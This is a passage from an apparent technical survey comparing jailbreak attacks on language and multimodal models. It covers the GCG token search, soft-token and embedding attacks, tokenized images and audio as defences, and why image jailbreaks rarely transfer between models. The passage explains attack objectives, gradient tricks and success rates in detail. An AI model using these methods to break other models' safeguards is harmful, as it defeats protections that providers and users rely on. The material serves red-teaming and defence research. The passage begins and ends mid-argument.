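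A deeper model also performed a new combination of tasks, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it scored only 1% when asked to replace each number with how many times it appeared. In a related test, fine-tuning no more parameters than a prefix has reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while the prefix stayed at 0%.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills learned in training but can't add entirely new ones. If so, jailbreaks succeed because safety training hides harmful skills without removing them. However, the evidence comes from toy models, and the analysis of soft prompts covers vectors placed before the user's text. It may not hold for soft tokens placed after the text, where Chen and colleagues put theirs.

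Other results suggest that prompting can do more. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a later proof that suitable prefixes can make a pretrained transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that even an untrained one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. The prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that averages known examples, giving the most weight to those nearest the query. Better approximation requires longer prompts, larger vectors or a wider network.

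*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs datasets that no soft prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer memorise. The datasets use two examples that share a token, so the outputs a prompt produces for one example limit what it can produce for the other.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also found a limit to soft prompts in practice. The model had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, and the new task used only two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved its predictions on this task but never made them optimal.

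These findings are compatible because they concern different networks and different prompt lengths. In Petrov and colleagues' designed transformer and Hsu and Lai's random one, the new behaviour comes from the vectors. Whoever computes those vectors must already know what the behaviour should be, which matters a great deal for misuse.

### From a forced string to harmful help

Someone who forces a model to print a weapon recipe must already have the recipe. Jiang and Haghtalab compare this to asking a model to repeat a text. The forced output may embarrass the provider, but it can't reveal private data or technical knowledge that the attacker lacks. A model that recites a forced protocol may also be unable to answer questions about it or adapt it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that a single vector can make a model reproduce a long passage by capturing the model's attention, a fragile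 form of steering, without storing information that the model can use flexibly.

When a jailbreak yields information the attacker doesn't already have, the attacker forces only the start of the reply. Jiang and Haghtalab write the reply as y = ab, where a is the forced opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", and b is the new information. Because a commits the reply to an answer, the model may continue with b from its own knowledge. How harmful b can be then depends on what the weights contain. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who remembers part of a deleted text might recover the rest in a similar way.

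A counting argument shows no clear advantage for vectors in this kind of attack. An opening of five tokens contains at most 85 bits, which five text tokens can also carry. Vectors are provably better at forcing long, exact strings from short prompts, but an attacker looking for new knowledge doesn't need to do that.

In some systems, though, the harm comes from the exact output. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a drone or robot arm, where an attacker may know precisely which movement would hurt someone. They prove that for one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of inputs that produces it. This holds even though the controller works step by step, because the attacker is assumed to control the new observation that arrives before each action. A language model that can run commands on a computer poses a similar risk if an attacker can make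 it issue a command to delete files. Such a command is short, however, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a text prompt that produces it.

These results neither identify nor rule out a harmful reply that vectors can produce but text prompts of ordinary length cannot. Safety training might prevent every text prompt from eliciting some piece of knowledge without removing it from the weights, and a vector that matches no token could still elicit it. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that no text prompt works. A failed search is not enough, because the text attacks on GPT-2 missed solutions that were known to exist.

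## How much harder it is to search over tokens than over vectors

The text attacks that missed known solutions on GPT-2 were part of a larger comparison between text and images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training holds up when an attacker optimises the input. In 2023, the answer depended heavily on whether that input was text or an image.

### Images worked and text mostly didn't

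For the text attacks, the researchers took harmless conversations and let the attacker choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. On Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

The image attacks started from random noise and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with a toxic phrase. They worked every time on all the open models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. Mini GPT-4 feeds its image vectors into a copy of Vicuna with unchanged weights. So although Vicuna had resisted the text attacks, it was not safe against optimised input in general.

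Either no short text could make Vicuna misbehave, or such text existed and the attacks were too weak to find it. The test on GPT-2 could tell these explanations apart because it used cases with known answers. For example, the model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close the bracket instead if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". Carlini and colleagues took many openings like "Barack" from Wikipedia and put every possible short token sequence in front of them, or a million random ones when there were too many to try. They then picked next tokens that turned up about once in a million tries. The attack had to find any 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens that produced the same rare token when placed before the opening.

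ARCA's success rate rose only gradually when it had more tokens to choose. It went from 11.1% to 14.6% with twice as many tokens and to 25.8% with five times as many, although the longer inputs also allowed more solutions.

Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture about better text attacks on two findings. Safety-trained models were already vulnerable to the vectors that images produce, and existing text attacks were missing solutions. These findings don't fully support the conjecture, because an image can produce vectors that no token has, and the missed solutions involved harmless tokens on a model with no safety training.

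### How gradients can guide a search over tokens

About a month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better text attack, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini and his co-author Milad Nasr also worked on it.

GCG adds a suffix, here of 20 tokens, to a harmful request. It tries to make the reply open by agreeing to the request and restating it, and its loss is

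L = −log p(target opening | request and suffix).

The target restates the request because a bare "Sure" would be too easy to elicit without a harmful answer, for example with a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. If g is the gradient at one position, replacing token u with token v should change the loss by roughly

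g · (e_v − e_u),

where e_u and e_v are the two tokens' embeddings. One backward pass supplies g for every position, so estimating all 640,000 changes takes little extra work. GCG shortlists the most promising replacements at each position, runs the model on a random sample of 512, and makes the replacement with the lowest actual loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats.

The estimate is rough because the new token is far from the old one. Suppose the loss on the straight line between two embeddings is 5 − 2t + 3t², where t runs from 0 at the old token to 1 at the new one. The slope at the start is −2, so the estimate predicts a fall from 5 to 3, but the actual loss at the new token is 6. Someone who can send vectors could stop a third of the way along, where the loss is about 4.67, but someone choosing tokens can't.

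*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calls candidates chosen this way "inherently noisy" and attributes failures on harder targets to this noise. The search can tolerate some error because it tests the shortlisted candidates on the model before choosing one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this tolerance to replace the computed gradient with a learned prediction, while still checking the candidates against the true loss.

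Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two tasks. In the first, the model had to output an exact harmful string, on average 16 tokens long. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2's chat model. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position before comparing replacements, succeeded on 25% and 3%. GBDA and a similar method, PEZ, succeeded on none with either model. In the second task, any real attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request counted as a success, and GCG succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2.

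These results supported the conjecture for both models. The separate searches on Llama 2 probably missed many suffixes that would have worked, so their failures don't show that the model was safe. When the researchers optimised one suffix against 25 requests together, it worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new requests.

### Searching over vectors directly

Someone who can supply vectors doesn't need a shortlist. Schwinn and colleagues kept GCG's objective but replaced the added tokens with up to 20 soft tokens. They adjusted all the soft tokens at once by following the sign of the gradient, with no limit on how far the vectors could move. They tested jailbreaks on Llama 2's chat model, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, a model built to classify unsafe text.

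They measured success in two ways. One measure used the first step at which the model gave the target opening, and by this measure 20 soft tokens succeeded on 68.5% of requests with Llama 2. For the other, cumulative measure, they sampled a reply every ten steps for 200 steps and counted a request as a success if any reply contained no refusal phrase. The success rate rose to 100%, partly because the attacker had 20 tries at each request.

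The first measure is closer to how Zou and colleagues scored GCG. On Llama 2, the vector attack's 68.5% is only moderately better than GCG's 56%, and on Vicuna its 93.3% is slightly worse than GCG's 99%. But the vector attack was much faster, needing nine steps on average to get the target opening. Schwinn and colleagues put it at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks.

They also compared attacking Llama 2 with soft tokens to removing its safety training by fine-tuning. They trained one set of soft tokens on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning for 50 steps reached a success rate of 88.8%. The soft tokens matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning needed. Training the soft tokens required no examples of harmful answers, whereas the fine-tuning used 100 harmful conversations. More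 fine-tuning steps or different data might have closed the gap, so the comparison is better evidence that the soft-token attack needs few resources than that it is stronger.

Schwinn and colleagues computed all their scores by checking replies for refusal phrases, which is a poor test of harm. Gibberish counts as a successful attack, and a harmful reply that ends with a warning can count as a refusal. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran both kinds of attack and counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. On Llama 3.2, the method from Schwinn and colleagues scored 82.7% when measured by refusal phrases and 18.1% when measured by the two judges. GCG's score on Vicuna dropped from 81.4% to 29.0%.

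| Model | Text suffix (GCG) | Soft tokens added after the request | Changes to the request's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

The added soft tokens beat GCG on three of the four models and lost on Llama 3.2. The last column is Li and colleagues' own attack, which makes small changes to the embeddings of the request without adding anything to the input. It leads partly because it could attack a request up to four times, with a different target opening each time, while the other methods had one pass. On a second set of requests, Li and colleagues' attack scored between 37.5% and 50%, and the added soft tokens did worse on Vicuna than BEAST, a text search that uses no gradients.

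Under stricter scoring, searching over vectors therefore still succeeds more often than searching over text, and it is also faster. But the size of the advantage depends on where the vectors are placed, and poorly placed vectors can do worse than a text search.

### Why rounding to tokens loses the attack

Combining the two methods by optimising vectors and then typing the nearest tokens usually fails, because the vectors that work tend to be either too far from any token or too close to the original one.

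Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* why the loss rises sharply when vectors far from any real token are rounded to tokens. One way to make text continuous is to fill each position with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the search ends with a position that is 40% "router", 35% "reset" and 25% "my". Rounding turns this into "router" and throws away 60% of the mixture, and it does something similar at every other position. GBDA and PEZ both search a continuous space and convert the result to tokens, which helps explain why they never produced the exact strings in Zou and colleagues' test.

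Li and colleagues' attack has the opposite problem, because it moves each embedding so little that the nearest token is still the original one. On all four models, rounding each embedding to its nearest token gave back the user's request word for word and removed the changes that had got past the model's refusal.

Hu and colleagues got around this by rounding gradually. Their search begins with broad mixtures and then limits how many tokens each position may contain. The average limit is

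S = e^w,

where w is the number of tokens in the target opening that the model still gets wrong. With five wrong tokens, a position can mix about 148 tokens. With none wrong, it can hold only one, so there is nothing left to round. They report that this method beat GCG on three models with about two-thirds of the computation and half the running time.

### How far token search has improved

Researchers have changed most parts of GCG since 2023. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes versions that change several tokens at once, penalise refusals directly or choose better places in the prompt for the added tokens. Another version trains a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones. The paper's own method runs many short searches and continues the promising ones, instead of running one long search.

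Most of these methods were published with their own tests, which makes progress hard to judge. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 of them, with equal computation, on a neutral task: choosing 15 tokens that make the model output ten random tokens. The budget was equivalent to roughly 290,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, close to what GCG originally used. The researchers also tuned the settings of the better methods automatically and had AI agents write new methods. Lower losses are better, and the average covers five open models.

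| Method | Average loss | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (2021) | 11.01 | 12.15 | 11.31 |
| ARCA (2023) | 7.11 | 9.51 | 8.72 |
| GCG (2023) | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 3.26 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Best published method, original settings | 3.23 | 3.41 | 2.15 |
| Best published method, tuned settings | 2.51 | 3.16 | 2.01 |
| One of the two best agent-written methods (2026) | 1.85 | 4.49 | 0.77 |

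If these losses are averages per target token, as their size suggests, a typical target token had a probability of about 1% with GCG and about 16% with the agent-written method. With tuning alone, GCG nearly matched the best of its successors at their original settings, so some of the apparent progress in earlier papers may have come from comparisons with a poorly tuned GCG. Progress also varied by model, and on Llama 2 the agent-written method did worse than the original GCG.

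The agents worked from a library of the published methods, repeatedly writing a new version, testing it and using the result to plan the next. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best tuned published method on its sixth experiment. It mostly recombined existing ideas. The method in the last row builds on Hu and colleagues' gradual rounding, so the strongest text search in this comparison searches over continuous vectors and slowly forces them back onto tokens.

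The agents had developed these methods only on random strings, but the improvement carried over to a more realistic task. The agents' best methods worked every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore instructions planted in outside text, while the best tuned published method worked 82% of the time. The attack only had to make the model print the word "Hacked".

Even so, text search misses solutions that exist, as it did on GPT-2. Fifteen tokens are enough to write out the ten target tokens and ask the model to repeat them. An agent running on GPT-5.5 noticed this and put the target into the search's starting point, which brought the loss on Qwen 2.5 down to 0.04. The best published method at its original settings had a loss of about 4 on that model. The researchers left the trick out of their main comparison because it doesn't measure how good a search method is, but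 it does prove that a low-loss solution existed.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with random characters showed that vector search can handle much longer exact strings than text search reliably can.

### What an attacker pays for using tokens

The earliest estimate of the cost is also the largest. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put text attacks at five to six orders of magnitude more expensive than attacks on images. They based this on running GCG against two models at once for 500 steps, with 512 candidates and one gradient per model at each step:

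2 × 500 × (512 + 1) = 513,000 model evaluations.

An image classifier, by contrast, can fail after a single gradient computation. The comparison is uneven, though, because changing an image's label is much easier than steering a chat model's reply.

Schwinn and colleagues' nine steps are a fairer baseline because both attacks aim for the same kind of opening. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so nine steps take about as much as 27 forward passes. A full GCG run on one model uses about 256,000, or roughly 9,500 times as many. This ratio is still on the high side because it compares Schwinn and colleagues' average time to a first success with GCG's whole budget, and GCG often succeeds sooner. The gap can also be far smaller. On Chameleon, a model that turns images into tokens, attacking through an image took only about a third as much computation as attacking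 through text.

Jain and colleagues asked whether better text optimisers would close the gap. The 2026 results suggest that it has narrowed on most models, since text attacks now reach much lower losses with the same computation. The results don't show by how much it has narrowed, because *Claudini* didn't run a vector attack on the same task, and Li and colleagues' results show that vector attacks have improved too. On Llama 2, text attacks show little sign of progress since GCG.

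The gap matters less than its size suggests, because vector attacks take so little computing to begin with. Hu and colleagues say that GCG can take up to an hour on a hard request. A vector attack 9,500 times faster would take less than half a second, but anyone able to run the model can also manage an hour of computing. A suffix that works on many requests reduces the computing needed for each one. Using tokens therefore only delays an attacker who has the weights.

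Searching over tokens also makes it harder for an attack to meet a second goal, such as fluency. Jain and colleagues tried a filter that blocks text to which the model assigns very low probability, and it caught practically all of GCG's suffixes because they read as gibberish. When they made GCG search for fluent text as well, its success rate soon fell below that of the plain harmful requests. They expect an attack on continuous inputs to meet both goals quickly. The filter also blocked about one in ten ordinary prompts, which made it too imprecise to use alone. Newer methods such as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* are designed to produce coherent text from the start.

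The difficulty of searching over tokens also makes defense harder. A common way to harden an image classifier is to attack it throughout training and teach it to resist. Each attack takes fewer than ten gradient steps. Jain and colleagues point out that generating a single GCG string can take hours even on several GPUs, which makes the same approach impractical for text.

The nine-step route needs the model's weights, so a customer sending vectors to a hosted model couldn't use it. But an attacker can build a text suffix on an open model and type it into a closed one, and Zou and colleagues found that this sometimes worked.

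## Whether converting images and sound into tokens restores protection

Some models, such as LongCat-Next, convert images and sound into codes from a finite list. An attacker who types text must choose among discrete tokens and cannot adjust the input gradually. Tokenising an image might impose the same handicap on an attacker who controls its pixels, depending on how the model converts the pixels into codes.

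### Rounding to the nearest code

The rounding step in an image tokenizer is called vector quantisation. For each encoder output vector hᵢ, the tokenizer passes on the code k whose codebook entry e_k minimises the distance ‖hᵢ − e_k‖.

Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. Encoder outputs below 0.5 become 0, and those above it become 1. If a change to the pixels moves the encoder's output from 0.30 to 0.31, the language model receives the same input and its loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. At 0.5 the code jumps from 0 to 1, so no gradient exists there. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* that ordinary gradient calculations therefore fail at this step unless a substitute is used for it.

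Developers face the same obstacle when they train a tokenizer. They often use a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. This gradient is inaccurate but good enough to train an encoder.

### A defence that relies on rounding

*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the missing gradient as a defence. The system builds on the design of LLaVA-1.5 but rounds the image vectors to a codebook of 16,000 entries before the language model receives them. It also summarises the whole picture with a code from a separate codebook of 128 entries, and refuses the picture if it associates that code with a forbidden category, such as guns or pornography.

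LLaVA-1.5 resisted an attack called ImgJP on 26.2% of harmful requests when the attack could change the pixels without limit, while Q-MLLM resisted it on all of them. Q-MLLM resisted an average of 98.4% of attacks across six test settings, two of which used pictures with harmful content drawn or written in them.

Over 2,000 steps, the attack's loss fell steadily on LLaVA-1.5, but on Q-MLLM it fell for about 250 steps and then stopped. Halving the step size weakened the attack further, because the changes almost never moved a vector to another code. Quadrupling the step size produced occasional jumps between codes and some further progress.

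These tests show that attacks designed for continuous images can fail when rounding blocks the gradient. But Zhao and colleagues report no attack that uses a substitute gradient, even though they used one to train the codebooks. They also say they can't guarantee that the defence resists random search, which needs no gradient.

### Attacking Chameleon through a stand-in

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) had already built such a substitute in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon, an open model from Meta that represents each image as 1,024 codes and processes them together with text tokens. They had the model's weights and could distort the image as much as they liked. For each of 80 harmful requests, they tuned an image for 500 steps to make the reply begin by agreeing to the request.

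To get a gradient, they trained a small network to stand in for the rounding. They tried two designs:

- The embedding shortcut turns each of the encoder's vectors directly into a vector for the language model. Its training rewarded it for pointing in the same direction as the embedding of the correct code.
- The one-hot shortcut gives every code a probability and feeds the language model a mixture of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

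With the stand-in in place, the attack succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the embedding shortcut and 71.3% with the one-hot shortcut. But an ordinary service would run Chameleon with its real tokenizer. When the researchers restored it, images made with the embedding shortcut never worked, while those made with the one-hot shortcut still worked on 47.5% of requests.

GCG's search over text tokens succeeded on 63.8% of the same requests, but needed nearly three times as much computation as the image attacks. Image attacks therefore look more effective and less computationally demanding while the stand-in is on, but with the real tokenizer they succeeded less often than text attacks. Tokenising the images removed their advantage in success rate but left Chameleon open to attack through either images or text.

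The researchers also tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful processing inside the model. Although its training used only text, it cut the success of image attacks to 3.8% or less, even with the stand-ins in place. GCG still succeeded 10.0% of the time.

### Attacks that live between the codes

Rando and colleagues don't explain why one set of images stopped working entirely, but those images probably worked only because their vectors lay between codebook entries, like soft tokens. The embedding shortcut can produce such vectors, and nothing in the search kept the images close to real codes. The real tokenizer would then have moved each vector to the nearest entry and made the attack fail. Hu and colleagues found the same problem when rounding optimised vectors to text tokens.

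The one-hot shortcut stays closer to what the real tokenizer can produce, depending on the temperature setting. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to a single code, and the gradient towards the others almost vanishes. A higher temperature spreads the probability across more codes, which helps the search but moves the mixture further from any real code.

| Temperature of the one-hot shortcut | Success with the real tokenizer | Success with the stand-in |
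|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 7.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 25.6% |

At temperatures of 2 and 4, the success rate barely changed with the real tokenizer restored. At 8 and 10, the mixtures were broad, and rounding made most of the attacks fail.

The stand-ins may also have been inaccurate. They learned from ordinary pictures, and an optimised image can look very different, so the search may have drifted towards images for which the stand-in poorly approximated the tokenizer. Under either explanation, the search scored 0% because it optimised for the wrong target. The one-hot shortcut found working images for 38 of the 80 requests, so the 0% doesn't show that Chameleon's tokenizer blocks harmful images.

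An attacker could improve the search by computing the loss through the real tokenizer and using a stand-in only for the gradient, as the straight-through estimator does.

### Why small changes to pixels flip codes

The gradient is missing only at the rounding step. The encoder before it is an ordinary smooth network, so an attacker can aim at the encoder's output and ignore the rounding. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, did this by choosing the change δ to an image x that maximises

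Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

within a perturbation budget. The attack pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from where they started, in the expectation that many will end up nearest to a different code. It doesn't use the codebook, the correct label or the language model.

They tested it on UniTok, a tokenizer with eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, using a classifier that labelled pictures from their codes. The attack could change each colour value by at most 2/255, or two steps on an 8-bit scale. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On two easier sets, it fell from 85.7% to 6.2% and from 99.2% to 7.1%. A stronger attack used gradients from the whole classifier, with a straight-through estimator to approximate them across the step that picks discrete codes. With the same limit on colour changes, it reduced average accuracy on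 the three sets from 84.1% to 0%.

The effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described explains how such small changes can matter. UniTok takes pictures of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Return to the codebook with entries 0 and 1, and suppose the encoder simply adds up all the pixel values with weights of average size 0.0002. If every pixel changes by 2/255 in the direction of its weight, the output moves by

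2/255 × 0.0002 × 196,608 ≈ 0.31.

When an encoder's output rises from 0.30 to 0.61, rounding changes the code from 0 to 1. Rounding can absorb small changes in that output, but the encoder may already have turned a tiny change in the pixels into a large one.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted the changed codes in TiTok, a tokenizer that describes each picture with 128 codes. In the larger of two versions, attacks within 2/255 changed an average of 122.8 codes when they fooled the model and 118.3 when they failed. Changing the codes is therefore easy but not enough to control the model, perhaps because many codes have neighbours with similar meanings.

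To get a particular result, an attacker can pull the encoder's vectors towards those of a chosen picture. In one example, a language model using UniTok described a photograph of a train as a panda in a zoo after changes of at most 4/255. This attack required access only to the tokenizer. With access to the language model too, the researchers turned the caption of a street scene into a request to transfer money to a numbered account. These are individual demonstrations with no reported success rate.

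### Training the encoder to resist

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to repair the tokenizers. For each training picture, they computed an attack on the encoder and adjusted the encoder so that the attacked picture produced nearly the same vectors as the unrepaired encoder had produced for the original picture. They left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. The table gives UniTok's average accuracy on the three sets of pictures under the stronger attack.

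| Budget used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UniTok) | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

The repair also helped a language model that answers questions about pictures. Attacks within 2/255 cut its average accuracy from 66.9% to 10.0% with the original UniTok, but only from 59.1% to 47.1% with the version trained at 8/255. Both versions round to the same codebook, so the improvement came from a more stable encoder.

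The protection weakens quickly when perturbations exceed the limit used in training. Against the attack on the encoder alone, the version trained at 8/255 kept 42.9% accuracy on ImageNet at that limit but only 3.8% at 16/255. This kind of training should therefore help most against a third party who has to keep the picture looking normal, and less against a user attacking their own chat session.

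### The same question for sound

SpeechGPT, a research model, uses an encoder called HuBERT to convert speech into units from a finite list. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked it in two stages. They first added 200 units to a spoken harmful question and searched, without using gradients, for replacements that lowered the model's loss. They then synthesised a recording and adjusted added noise until HuBERT converted it into the chosen units.

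The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across six kinds of forbidden request, compared with 23% for the spoken questions alone. When the researchers optimised every unit and left out the spoken question, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. The test used only ten questions of each kind, and the scoring was mostly manual. Even so, a finite list of speech units didn't stop the attackers from choosing a harmful sequence and then producing a sound to match it.

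Attackers can also try to compute a gradient through the speech tokenizer. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a way to do this with Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice of a single code with a smooth approximation.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested more directly whether rounding helps. They made small changes to recordings that moved the outputs of several speech encoders, then measured how well a small language model recognised spoken commands. For StableToken, a tokenizer designed to tolerate noise, they compared the vectors before and after rounding.

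| Recording | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Speech with random noise | 95.4 | 89.5 |
| Speech with optimised changes | 35.0 | 27.9 |

Rounding gave no protection here, and the score was lower after rounding in every case. The tokenizer's tolerance of random noise also poorly predicted its performance under attack. On another tokenizer, optimised changes altered 99.88% of the codes, while random noise of equal energy altered 56.12%. A tokenizer the researchers trained on attacked recordings scored 77.9 under attack, measured before rounding. This attack garbles speech and doesn't jailbreak a model, so it shows how unstable the codes are but not how easily an attacker can choose them.

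### How weak attacks make rounding look strong

Prescott and colleagues studied rounding as a filter in front of speech recognition. A neural audio codec converts the recording into codes and back into sound before the recogniser receives it. They attacked Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, by altering recordings by at most 0.001 on a scale where the loudest sample is 1. Without the filter, the attack raised the word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%. With a codec called EnCodec as the filter, the rate under attack was 10.53%.

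That attack ignored the codec. The researchers next used a straight-through estimator to attack the codec and recogniser together, with a budget five times as large. The error rate was still only 7.10%, which made the defence look excellent. Their third attack replaced the rounding with a weighted average of codebook entries, giving entry e_j a weight proportional to

exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ),

where r is the vector to be rounded. A large τ spreads the weight over many entries, and a small one puts nearly all of it on the nearest. The attack lowered τ as it went, much as Hu and colleagues gradually narrowed their mixtures of text tokens.

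This attack did far more damage when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number. The codec hadn't changed, so much of its apparent strength had come from poor gradients. The same caution applies to Q-MLLM's perfect scores until someone tests it with an attack adapted to its codebook.

Lossy compression can mislead testers in a similar way. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) altered recordings to make audio models produce a chosen phrase, even after the recordings had been compressed with Opus, a common audio format. Changes optimised directly in the waveform succeeded at most 26% of the time, even though the optimisation had included compression. When the researchers instead optimised changes to the vectors inside a neural codec and decoded the result into sound, the attacks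 succeeded 85.5% of the time on average at moderate compression, because most of the energy in these changes lay in the low frequencies that Opus preserves.

### A finite code that an attacker can steer

Text tokens and image codes both come from finite lists, but an attacker can control image codes gradually. Typed text gives the attacker only a choice between separate tokens, whereas small changes to an image's pixels gradually move the encoder's output towards one code or another. The attacker can follow the encoder's gradient up to the step that rounds this output to a code, then use a smooth approximation of that step to calculate gradients through it. Using a finite list of codes makes the search as hard as it is for text only if the attacker lacks this gradual control.

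The finite list doesn't restrict the model's input very tightly either. TiTok represents a picture as 128 codes, each from a list of 8,192 entries, which gives 13 bits per code and 1,664 bits per picture. A 20-token suffix in Llama 3's vocabulary carries about 340 bits. An image can therefore have far more possible combinations than a text attack normally uses.

A tokenizer still excludes vectors that lie between its codes, and an embedding interface would let them in. On Chameleon, restoring the real tokenizer removed a third of the better attack's successes and all of the other's. For models that tokenize their images, this supports the cautious argument, because accepting vectors would give attackers inputs that no picture can produce. It supports the argument less for the more common models that pass on image vectors without rounding, since their users can already reach many points between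 the embeddings of real tokens.

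## Whether attacks work on models whose weights are hidden

Attackers who can't see a closed model's weights can develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with text suffixes, which sometimes transferred. Images are easier to optimise than text on an open model, so they might seem a better choice for this kind of attack.

### Images that broke only the models they were built on

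*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models that accept images. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few image encoders and language models in many ways, so the researchers could check whether transfer depended on a shared encoder, a shared language model or the training data.

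They tuned each image to minimise

L = −Σ log p(harmful answer | request, image),

where the sum runs over many pairs of requests and answers. One image therefore had to work for many different requests. When they attacked several models together, they also added up the losses of those models. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful each reply was.

The tuned image always broke the model it was built on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. It had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once had improved transfer in earlier work on classifiers and text, but it didn't help here. Three images were each tuned on a group of eight models, and each broke all eight on new requests but no model outside its group. Breaking eight models took about as many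 steps as breaking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between models that were nearly identical.

| How the second model differed from the attacked one | Score for harmful, useful replies on the second model |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack |
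| Same starting weights, but the adapter was trained alone first | No transfer |

The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%. Transfer improved when the researchers attacked eight closely related models together. The resulting image worked almost as well as possible on a ninth related model. The model whose adapter had been trained alone first was again the exception and resisted even this attack.

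Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Rando and colleagues separately found that their jailbreak images didn't transfer between Chameleon models.

### Why the same change can help on one model and do nothing on another

Gupta and colleagues explain these failures with two networks that give identical answers but store information differently. The first network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries, and multiplies it by a vector of weights w:

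f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network rotates φ(x) and rotates its weights to match. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x. Any change to x itself therefore affects them equally.

Now suppose an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal vector instead of changing x. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation by which the two networks differ. In two dimensions, for example, the first network's output might be the horizontal coordinate of its internal vector, and the second's might be the vertical coordinate. Adding 0.5 to the horizontal coordinate would then raise the first output by 0.5 and leave the second unchanged.

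If the attacker can make a change of limited length, the best δ for the first network points along w. Gupta and colleagues divide its effect on the second network by its effect on the first to get the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,
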